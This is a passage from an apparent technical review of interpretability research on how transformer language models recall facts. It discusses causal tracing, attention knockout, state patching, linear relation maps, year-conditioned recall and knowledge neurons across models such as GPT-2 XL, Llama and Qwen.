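| Type of completion | Subject tokens blocked | Non-subject tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Shortcuts with invented names | No clear drop | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |
| Correct CounterFact answers (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 35–45% |

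Saynova and colleagues conclude that the 2023 findings are largely valid but seem to average over recall and guesswork. When the model recalls a fact, it depends more on the subject than in the original results, extraction events are more common, and early information from the non-subject tokens matters less. They suggest that MLPs at the final position produce the answer when the model uses a shortcut, so a sample with many shortcuts would overstate the role of these MLPs in recall.

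Mixing has a different effect on causal tracing. When Saynova and colleagues combined examples of exact recall, guesswork and shortcuts in equal parts, the result looked much like the one for exact recall alone. An average over correct answers can therefore suggest a mechanism that the model didn't use for most of them.

Exact recall depends relatively little on the non-subject tokens, which is odd because the model needs the relation to select the right fact. This may be partly because the answer is a place for six of the seven relations in the dataset, such as a birthplace, a country of citizenship or the place where a band formed. For someone strongly associated with Singapore, "Singapore" could be the right answer to several of these questions, so the model would need only rough information about the relation. Exact recall might depend more on the non-subject tokens in a dataset with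 more varied relations.

The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is also small, with 1,322 prompts built from 191 facts, and every prompt puts the subject first. Saynova and colleagues describe their filters for shortcuts as leaky. They also report causal tracing for the Llama 2 models, with similar conclusions, but they report knockout results only for GPT-2 XL.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much information attention carries from the subject to the final position in Llama 3 8B, instead of blocking that attention. The flow was large in the middle layers when the model gave a correct fact. It was just as clear when the model gave a wrong answer that it associated with the subject, but consistently lower when the error was unrelated to the subject. A strong flow is therefore a sign that the model is relying on its associations with the subject, whether or not they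 are true.

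## Swapping internal states between prompts

Blocking and deletion remove part of the computation and measure how much the prediction suffers. Patching instead inserts a state from another run. The claim that middle-layer MLPs recall a fact at the last subject token comes from a patching experiment that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL in 2022 and called causal tracing.

### How causal tracing works

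Causal tracing needs three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model can no longer tell which landmark it is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
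3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but replace one state, at one position and one layer, with its saved clean version. The model then continues from there without further interference.

If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ the probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ the probability after restoring state $h$, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_* \qquad\quad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

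A state with a large indirect effect can bring the answer back even though the rest of the subject's computation is still noisy.

Meng and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. This effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer, was the new finding. Restoring states in the last layers at the final position also had large effects, as expected.

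The researchers then restored the outputs of sublayers instead of whole states. A single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention was more important at the final position, peaking around layer 32.

Meng and colleagues also ran the test that Choe and colleagues later repeated on newer models, in which the MLP outputs at the last subject token keep their noisy values after a state is restored. Restored states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at noisy values produced no such contrast. The prediction therefore depends on what the MLPs in between do to the subject's state. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall the subject's properties,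 and they chose where ROME edits a fact accordingly.

### What noise in the subject can reveal

Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it can locate information about the subject but can't establish whether that information includes the attribute. The middle MLPs might write "Seattle" into the state, or they might merge "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one particular landmark. Both accounts of factual recall require this merging. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a proposed mechanism by varying everything it is supposed to use, which for factual recall would include the relation.

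Noise is also an input that never occurs in ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP test on GPT-2 XL with a second real subject in place of the noise, so the corrupted run might be about the Colosseum instead of a garbled Eiffel Tower. The clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 was no longer prominent. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a real subject, depending on how many layers they restored together. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, though they don't dismiss the noise results as illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, real replacements gave a more concentrated result than noise.

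The difference may also arise because two landmarks have a lot in common. Swapping one for the other hides whatever the MLPs contribute to the shared information, such as that the subject is a building in a famous city. Noise destroys this shared information too, so some of the recovery that Meng and colleagues measured may come from restoring the subject's general type, which makes any famous city more likely, rather than from restoring the individual fact.

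The size of the peak also depends on the width of the window, meaning how many layers are restored at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. The height of the peak is therefore a risky measure of how much knowledge those layers contain.

Individual traces also vary more than the average suggests. Meng and colleagues show several in which the last subject token is not decisive. When the model predicts the maker of Windows Media Player, the important state is at "Windows". Its prediction that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo does not depend on "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame". The last example looks less like recall and more like guessing from a name, which Saynova and colleagues found among correct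 CounterFact answers.

### One fact, several layers

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for running causal traces and edits, and use it on GPT-2 XL to see what happens when they reword a question. The traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location moved as follows:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
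| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, causal tracing pointed to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. These are single cases, which Benz and colleagues chose to demonstrate the tool. They report similar variation for other facts, though the traces tended to fall in the same region of the model. They give no statistics and say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They conclude only that causal tracing may not be precise enough to assign a fact to a single layer.

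The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes their clean states at "Tower" identical in every layer. The shift in the maximum effect from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from how later positions use that state, or from chance variation in the noise, and not from the model retrieving the fact at a different depth in the subject's state. If several neighbouring layers have almost the same effect, a small change of either kind could move the maximum by four layers. The shift makes it harder to pick one layer to edit, but it isn't evidence that the subject's state depends on the query.

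### Causal tracing in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports the restoration test on newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, early MLPs had the largest effects, as in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek distillation of the same size, restoring early attention outputs had unusually large effects, strongly concentrated in the fourth layer. Yet holding attention outputs at their noisy values did little harm in Qwen, which redundancy could explain.

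Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced facts in two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject and restored the output of a whole set of experts at the final position. This brought back part of each model's preference for the true attribute over a false one, most strongly at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3 and in a broad band of middle layers in Mixtral.

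In Qwen3, one of the layer's 128 experts accounted for about half of the recovery. The effect was specific to the fact, since an update taken from a different fact gave no recovery. But restoring the right update never made the correct answer rank first. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out, and reproducing the layer's effect required restoring both active experts together.

If retrieval depends on the query, networks of this kind at the final position should produce the attribute. However, the same recovery would occur if attention had already delivered the attribute and the experts only strengthened it. Lu and colleagues patched only the final position and say their results don't identify where the model stores the knowledge.

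### Freezing the subject's state

In causal tracing, researchers test whether a clean state can repair a noisy run. Hochman and colleagues instead test, without adding noise, how many layers the model needs to process the subject. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". In a test they call locking, they copy the subject's state after a given layer into all later layers. The subject's state becomes sufficient at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" under locking.

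Hochman and colleagues applied this to 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models. On average, the state was sufficient after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and after layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. The model still depends on the subject after that point. When they replaced the locked state with another subject's state, the answer was wrong in more than 99% of cases.

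This result is consistent with early enrichment, but it doesn't prove that the subject's state is independent of the relation. Most of the prompts, including the one about Merkel, put the relation before the subject, so the causal mask allows "mother tongue" to affect the state at "Merkel" from the first attention layer onwards. The state that suffices after layer 4.6 may therefore already be adapted to a question about language.

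Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, except that Llama's computation ended in later layers when the subject came first. This would be expected if seeing the relation earlier helps the model process the subject. But there were few such prompts, Qwen didn't show the effect, and the researchers leave the question to future work.

### Which layers the subject needs

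Hochman and colleagues next looked for a minimal set of layers, one from which they could not remove any layer without losing the answer. They used a second prompt with a different subject and answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model predicts "English". The search starts from Merkel's embeddings and skips as many layers as possible. Skipped layers receive the states for Bill Gates, so they can't contribute anything about Merkel. In the example, jumping from the embeddings straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". The search then looks for the furthest possible jump from the output of layer 4, which leads to layer 8.

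The resulting sets averaged 5.9 members in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embeddings. The sets skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues conclude that a fact is spread over several layers, contrary to the view that it resides in a particular MLP. The data show that several layers have to process the subject, but not that each holds part of the fact. As the researchers say, a necessary layer might extract the attribute, prepare the subject's state for extraction, or convert an extracted value into a usable form.

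When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to end at any layer, they found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer and ended much deeper, on average after layer 13.9 in Llama and layer 18.1 in Qwen. There are probably more, because the greedy search doesn't try every combination. But the search forces the model to work around skipped layers, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may be remnants of training that play no part in a normal run. The depth of these sets also depended on the method. They ended three to four layers later when skipped layers received a frozen state for Merkel instead of the state for Bill Gates.

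### When the final state is not enough

After finding a minimal set, the researchers tested whether the final subject state it produced was enough on its own to produce the answer. They inserted this state into all later layers and gave the earlier layers the other subject's states. The model failed to give the correct answer for 44.5% of the primary sets (those that end at the normal point of sufficiency) in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. For many facts, then, the later positions also use earlier versions of the subject's state.

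Some of these failures may occur even when the state for Merkel is adequate, because the later positions pick up information about Bill Gates first, and this misleading information competes with what they then pick up about Merkel. Another version of the test avoided this conflict by inserting Merkel's final state into every layer. The insertion still failed in 37.0% of cases in Llama and 62.7% in Qwen, but it gave the earliest layers a vector in a form they would normally never process. Neither version therefore gives a reliable estimate of how often the final state is actually incomplete.

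Hochman and colleagues ran a more specific test that supports the same interpretation. They checked whether the layers in a set only transform the subject's state or also need to pass information to later positions. Half of the primary sets in Llama and 64% in Qwen contained at least one layer that had to pass information on. In about 15% of all sets, even the first layer had to do this, which surprised the researchers because they didn't expect the attribute to be available there.

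An enriched subject can't explain a transfer from the first layer, because the MLPs have not yet enriched anything. The transferred state must be close to the raw name. A later position could then use parts of the name to look up the answer or, for a name such as "Sven", to guess it. For these facts at least, it seems too simple to say that the model completes a subject vector and then extracts the answer from it.

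The evidence doesn't favour a simple version of the opposing account either, in which the model first explicitly identifies the subject and later looks up facts about it. The researchers inserted subject states into an unrelated prompt that elicits a description, and checked whether the model produced the subject's full name. With states from the primary sets, it did so for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. These low rates are weak evidence against an identity stage, because a state can identify a person without enabling the model to produce the name in that particular prompt.

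### Changing the relation as well as the subject

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swaps internal states between prompts with different questions. The experiments use four models and eight templates, such as "The capital of France is", "The official language of France is" and "The past tense of walk is". Agarwal calls whatever fills the slot the "entity", whether it is a country or a verb. In factual prompts, the entity is the subject.

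Each test copies the state at the final position of a donor prompt into the final position of a receiver prompt, at every second layer. To trace the relation, the receiver is a question about the capital of France and the donor is a question about the language of France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "French", the copied state controls which relation the model applies. To trace the subject, the donor is a question about the capital of Japan, and the transfer succeeds if the answer becomes "Tokyo". Agarwal considers the relation or the subject to take control at the first tested layer where more than 40% of its transfers succeed, provided the next tested layer also exceeds 40%.

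| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes control | Subject takes control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 50%, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers. The order stays the same in all four models at every threshold Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, and it matches the order that Geva and colleagues inferred from attention knockout.

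The relation test has a possible flaw. When the donor prompt is about the language of France, its state might already contain the answer "French", so the swap would transfer an answer instead of a relation. To exclude this, Agarwal uses a donor prompt about the official language of Japan, while the receiver prompt is still about the capital of France. If the state carries only the relation, the model should combine "language" with France and output "French", but if it carries the donor's answer, the model should output "Japanese". An output of "Paris" would mean that the swap had no effect.

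The most common result of a successful swap was "French" in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late layers. The change came within two layers of the point where the subject began to determine the answer in the earlier test. In a wrong-entity control, which uses the same kind of mismatched donor, Agarwal counted the two outcomes at the layer where the relation had the most influence. The model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the donor's answer in at most 11%. Replacing the donor state with random vectors produced almost no answers of either type. The middle-layer state therefore contains a usable representation of the relation before it contains the donor's subject or answer.

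The answer "Japanese" is harder to interpret. Agarwal counts it as a win for the entity, but it is the donor's complete answer, so it reflects the donor's relation as well as its subject. In the late layers, even states from unrelated prompts produced the donor's answer in more than 90% of cases. This is unsurprising, because the model is about to compute its output from the replaced state.

### Early availability at the subject

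Agarwal also copied the state at the subject's own position, from "Japan" to "France". In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the final position almost never worked. In late layers, copying the state at the final position worked in 88% to 97% of cases, and copying it at the subject's position worked in only 2% to 4%. Agarwal describes the subject's late arrival at the final position as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge".

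The 90% to 100% success rate is weaker evidence about knowledge than this phrase suggests. In the earliest layers, the state at "Japan" is little more than the word's embedding, so inserting it into the France prompt is almost the same as typing "Japan". The model then has nearly all its layers left to find the capital. Success there shows that the subject's identity is available early, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that "Tokyo" is available early too.

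The shift from the subject to the final position isn't specific to stored facts either. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift in three models on a task that requires no factual knowledge. In the prompt, a linguist will see a student, and the model has to complete a passive version of the sentence with "linguist". The answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to move it. One would expect this kind of shift whenever a left-to-right model needs information from an earlier word.

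### What the order of arrival supports

The France and Japan test does provide some evidence about the subject's state. All of Agarwal's templates put the relation first, so the model computed its state at "France" after processing "The capital of". Yet the model could still answer "French" from that state when the final position received a request for a language. Across the templates, this worked in about four out of five cases at the best layer. An earlier relation therefore does not narrow the subject's state to the requested attribute. The state might contain both "Paris" and "French", or it might contain neither and only identify France. Many of the templates concern word forms, such as the past tense and present participle of "walk", and for these, identifying the word would be enough.

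Both accounts can explain the order of arrival. Under relation-agnostic enrichment, the relation arrives first and selects an attribute, and the later takeover happens when "Tokyo" arrives. Under query-dependent retrieval, information identifying Japan arrives later, and MLPs at the final position combine it with the relation. Agarwal's test replaces the whole state at the final position, so a state that encodes "capital" and "Japan" can produce the same output as one that already encodes "Tokyo".

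In Qwen2.5 3B, the subject takes control only at layer 32 of 36, where the copied state starts to determine the answer in a substantial share of cases. This leaves little room for a lookup afterwards, but information about Japan could have reached the final position several layers earlier, and the lookup could already have taken place before layer 32.

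## Whether one subject vector serves every relation

In the toy enrichment design, each relation has one fixed operation, such as the owner selector, that works on every subject's vector. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such operations in GPT-J, with further tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

### A linear map for each relation

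They asked whether one matrix and one constant vector can stand in for everything the model does between subject and attribute:

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the last subject token after some intermediate layer, and $o$ is the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model predicts the attribute. Each relation $r$ has its own $W_r$ and $b_r$, which are the same for all its subjects.

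Hernandez and colleagues did not train $W_r$ on correct answers. They computed it from the model itself. Let $F$ be the function by which the remaining layers turn $s$ into $o$ for a given prompt. Its derivative at one subject $s_0$ is a matrix $W$, the Jacobian, which records how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. For subjects close to $s_0$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - W s_0$$

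The researchers averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight example subjects per relation. The averaged matrix underestimated how much $o$ varies between subjects, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capitals, so they multiplied the matrix by a constant (2.25 in GPT-J). They also chose the layer for $s$ separately for each relation.

The researchers tested 47 relations, which included facts, common-sense knowledge, word forms and stereotypes, and kept only the examples that the model completed correctly. They measured a map's faithfulness by how often its top token matched the model's own prediction for new subjects. The full map matched 59% of predictions on average. When they set $W_r$ to zero, so that the map gave the same output for every subject, it still matched 17%. For 48% of the relations, the full map recovered the attribute for most subjects.

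Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards to test whether the model uses the information that the map extracts. They calculated what change to the vector for Miles Davis should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made the change, and let the model continue. Such edits produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average. However, they describe the altered vector as an approximation of the vector for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, so the edit may have changed who the subject is as well as what he plays.

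### What success and failure imply

A working map rules out one form of query-dependent retrieval, in which each fact has its own neuron. In the toy version, the neuron that links Beats Music to Apple is inactive for every other company, so its derivative is zero for those companies. A matrix averaged over them would not include the link, and the map would fail on every company outside the eight examples.

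It doesn't rule out all later lookup, though. The derivative passes through all the remaining layers, including the attention heads' weights. If a head's matrix links each company's identity to its owner, that link is linear, and $W_r$ will include it even if the owner was never in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues found heads that seem to store such links.

Hernandez and colleagues also applied their method to the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, and the resulting map was much less faithful. The early layers therefore do something necessary, but this result, like those from causal tracing, doesn't show whether they add attributes or only work out what the name refers to.

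The failures are a bigger problem for enrichment. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the researchers tried matched more than 6% of its predictions for that relation at any layer. If the vector for a company had a separate subspace for its chief executive, as in the toy design, a linear map should be able to read it. The linear methods failed most often on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer, and that it uses a more complicated encoding that may involve several layers.

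A simpler explanation is query-dependent retrieval, where the company's vector doesn't contain the name and the model looks it up later. But a failed linear map can't confirm this, because the vector might contain the name in a non-linear form, or the average of eight derivatives might be a poor estimate of a linear map that does exist.

### Which relations have linear maps

Later work suggests that backward edits succeed more often for facts that appear more often in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the subject and attribute of a fact appear together in the public training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. Across 25 factual relations, these counts correlated at 0.82 with the success of backward edits. Counts of the subject alone or the attribute alone correlated less strongly,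 at 0.66 and 0.59.

Edits worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J or 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training. A model might therefore retrieve common facts by a simple readout and rarer ones in some other way, although a correlation across relations can't establish this for individual facts.

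*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a predictor that uses no information about the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues placed each subject in the neutral prompt "X is known for" and used the model's derivative to rank tokens by how strongly the subject's vector promotes them in that prompt. They then checked how high the model's answers to questions about 28 relations ranked.

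In OLMo 3 7B, the linear map matched the model's prediction for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Across relations, the neutral ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with this match rate, compared with 0.46 for counts of how often the subject and attribute appeared together. The correlation for the neutral ranking was positive in all seven models tested, ranging from 0.43 to 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation has a good linear map largely because its subjects readily evoke the answer, as a country does its capital.

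The attributes rate that Geva and colleagues used as evidence of enrichment did not predict higher faithfulness. The correlation was −0.40 in OLMo 3 7B, −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and between −0.22 and zero in the other models. This makes sense if the rate mostly measures words on the same topic as the subject.

Some maps look better than they are because they have few answers to choose from. Researchers score only the first token, so the model's answer to where someone studied was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match those 54 answers without any information about the individual. Rohweder and colleagues also acknowledge that their result is a correlation. The result doesn't show that the answer was already in the subject's vector, since they too used a derivative through the later layers.

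#### How specific the maps are

Even a successful map may extract a broader property than the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract coarse properties. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a dish to its country both extract a general "country of" property. This weakens the case for a vector with a separate subspace for every relation.

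Each map adds a part that depends on the subject, $W_r s$, to a constant, $b_r$. To see which part specifies the relation, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant from the capital map with the subject part from the largest-city map. They tested this hybrid on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It gave 12 correct capitals, as many as the original capital map, while the constant alone gave none. The reverse combination gave 8 correct largest cities, compared with 12 for the original largest-city map. For 24 athletes, a similar exchange between sport and playing position changed the number of correct answers by no more than two.

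The subject part can thus serve two relations, with the constant determining which answer ranks first. This is close to the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues describe. But the questions in each pair are closely related, and the original maps got only 12 of 22 countries right, while the model got all of them. Taking the subject part from the neutral prompt instead reduced the number of correct capitals to 7 and the number of correct largest cities to 4.

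### Moving a subject from one question to another

So far, we have assumed that the subject's vector is the same for every relation and asked what later layers can read from it. But the vector may differ between prompts, for example between "The owner of Beats Music is" and "The founder of Beats Music is".

Most of the prompts Hernandez and colleagues used begin with worked examples, so the model processes the relation before it reaches the subject. For instance, "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" comes before "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The researchers also applied their maps to vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and obtained similar faithfulness. For relations that have good maps, mentioning the relation earlier seems to make little difference to what a map can extract from the subject's vector.

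In another test, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital. GPT-J almost always repeated "Oslo" in such prompts. Yet a linear map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true attribute first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The true attribute could often still be read from the subject even though the preceding text contradicted it.

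*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing one subject after different relations. Wang and Xu moved states between prompts in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In one test, they took the states at all the subject's tokens in the first 15 of 32 layers from a question about one relation and used them to replace the subject's states in a question about a different relation and subject. For example, the states for France from a question about its currency might replace those for Japan in "The capital of Japan is", making "Paris" the right answer. In a second test they moved the states at the relation's tokens, and in a third they moved both.

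The table gives the range of success rates over six relations, such as a country's capital and a product's maker.

| States moved | "The [relation] of [subject] is" | "Given [subject], its [relation] is" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 92.4–97.1% | 95.3–97.3% |
| Relation | 92.3–93.7% | 93.2–94.9% |
| Subject and relation | 89.2–92.5% | 88.5–92.7% |

The right-hand column serves as a control because the subject's vector there can contain nothing about the relation. The 3% to 5% shortfall in the first row must therefore come from the transplant itself. When the relation comes first, the average success rate falls by only about two percentage points, and the largest drop, for a product's maker, is from 97.3% to 92.4%. So an earlier question about something else does little to make a subject's vector unsuitable for a new one.

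This agrees with Agarwal's result that a model can answer a question about France's language from a state computed after "The capital of". Neither test shows that the state contained the answer. Wang and Xu's transplants include the earliest layers, so later positions could have looked up the capital from little more than the country's name. Wang and Xu also kept only facts that the model answers correctly in both word orders, which favours well-known facts and left fewer than 30 facts for some relations.

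Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, examined what attention takes from the subject when the model already has the relation. They gave four Llama and Qwen models a complete sentence with the names blanked out, then had them fill in the blanks. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of five relations the sentence expressed, using the outputs of the attention heads just before the second name. It was right about 90% of the time. When they gave the classifier only the part of each output that came from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

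The information that leaves the subject therefore differs between relations, but the subject's own state may not have changed. The attention heads may attend to it differently for each relation. The classifier may also detect the type of subject, since only people are subjects of a relation such as "child", while other relations are about places or organisations.

### A year placed before the subject

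*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that earlier words can change a subject's state in a way that affects the answer. Niwa et al. studied facts that change over time, such as Cristiano Ronaldo playing for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. Every prompt has the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", so the year comes before the subject and the relation after it.

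The study covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a DeepSeek distillation of Llama. Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects and relations for which a model gave correct answers that differed across at least two years. Each prompt starts with five completed examples, none with the same year, subject or relation as the question. The model therefore has no indication of the relation when it processes Ronaldo's name.

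The first experiment used attention knockout to find where the year enters. Stopping the subject from attending to the year in early to middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer. Stopping the final position from attending to the year had an effect from the middle layers onwards. Stopping the relation's words from attending to it mattered much less. This suggests that the year enters by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the final position.

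The first route was tested by inserting the state at the last subject token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. This made "Real Madrid" more likely and "Juventus" less likely, but barely changed the probabilities of answers that are correct for other years. The effect appeared in all four models and was strongest in the middle layers.

The year may merely add a general "2010" marker to the state, the same for every subject. Niwa and colleagues estimated such a marker from the average difference between other subjects' 2010 and 2020 states, and added it to the 2020 state. They also stopped all later positions from attending to the year, so that only the state carried information about it. The table shows how much of the difference between the two years' answers each version recovered, at the layer where the versions differed most.

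| Model | Actual state from the other year | State with general year marker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek distillation of Llama 8B | 0.24 | −0.01 |

A general marker accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect. The rest is specific to the subject.

Because the relation comes later, the model must have formed this state before processing whether the question was about Ronaldo's team or something else. Relation-agnostic enrichment predicts this if enrichment can add the facts for a given year to the subject. But the state could also encode a more specific identity, such as "Ronaldo in 2010", which later layers use to look up the team. The control rules out a year marker that is the same for all subjects, but it doesn't rule out a state that combines person and year.

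### How the relation selects and how the year gets around the subject

Niwa and colleagues next changed the relation while keeping the year and the subject. Since the relation comes last, the state at the subject stayed the same, but the final position read it through a different set of attention heads. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation redistributed attention to the subject among the heads much more than changing the year did.

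Attention heads differ in how much their attention to the subject depends on the relation. Removing what the most sensitive 10% of heads carry from the last subject token to the final position changed the model's top answer in about 63% of prompts in Llama, 52% in Qwen and Ministral, and 67% in the DeepSeek model. Removing an equal number of heads with contributions of similar size changed it in only 8% to 12% of prompts, and removing heads sensitive to the year changed it in 2% to 5%.

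Selection would work this way if one subject vector served many relations, with different heads reading it for different questions. But the same heads could also do the lookup.

On the direct route, by contrast, the signal from the year has almost no effect on the answer until MLPs at the final position process it. Niwa and colleagues took the signal that attention carries from the year to the final position in the 2010 prompt and added it in the 2020 prompt. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers, but at most 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the final position at their 2020 values. In unmodified runs, the MLPs that favoured the answer for the right year were in the upper layers.

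If retrieval depends on the query, we would expect MLPs at the final position to play a role like this. But the subject's state may already have supplied both teams as candidates, with the MLPs only using the year to choose between them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it changes the signal from the year and leaves the subject in place.

The two routes seem to run in parallel. When the researchers let only one route carry the year at a time, the two gains added up to within 5% of the gain from both together in three models, and to 7% less than that gain in the DeepSeek model. Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the direct one. Of the prompts that benefited from either route, 73% to 82% benefited from both, but only 42% to 66% did when the researchers ignored small gains.

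The balance depends on the relation, and the models largely agree about which facts rely on which route.

| Relation | Share of the year's effect that runs through the subject |
|---|---|
| Position held | 64–75% |
| Employer | about 50% |
| Member of sports team | 20–46% |
| Owned by (three models) | 14–34% |

For a question like the Beats Music one, most of the information about the year bypasses the subject. Niwa and colleagues don't know which properties of a relation determine the balance. They tested only English prompts in this format, with years as the condition. They also could not move the year after the subject without making the sentences unnatural.

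### Subject-first and relation-first prompts

When a prompt gives the subject before any mention of the relation, the subject's vector cannot depend on the relation. This does not guarantee that the same vector can serve every relation. Evidence from linear maps suggests that it can for about half of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested. For others, such as a company's chief executive, the model needs something more complicated than a fixed linear map.

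For relation-first prompts, a weaker version of the claim holds. The subject's state remains usable for a different question, at least for well-known facts, but the relation may still change it. If a year can shift the state towards one of the subject's teams, "the owner of" could in principle shift it towards the owner. Guo and colleagues found that diffusion models combine relation and subject in this way.

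Word order also affects how clearly the stages separate. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when the relation comes first in the prompt, it still influences the final position before the subject does, but the gap is less obvious. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the relation's words did more damage in this order, and that the effect spread across all layers. They attribute this to the special role of the first position. Hernandez and colleagues found that word order hardly affected their linear maps, which matched 78% of predictions with "X plays the sport of" and 81% with "What sport does X play? They play". But both figures come from prompts with worked examples, so the relation had already appeared before the subject in either case.

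A stricter test would swap one company's vectors between prompts beginning "The owner of" and "The chief executive of" at a single middle layer, and prevent later positions from using the company's states from before the swap. If the model's answers stayed the same even for relations without a linear map, the case for relation-agnostic enrichment in relation-first prompts would be much stronger.

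## What individual neurons show

The experiments so far changed whole vectors or whole sublayers. MLP neurons are much smaller units, and the two accounts differ on whether the important neurons respond to the subject alone or only to the subject and relation together.

### The search for knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the neurons behind individual facts. They turned each fact into fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored MLP neurons by how much each one contributes to the probability of the right answer. The score uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing up the credit for a network's output:

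$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

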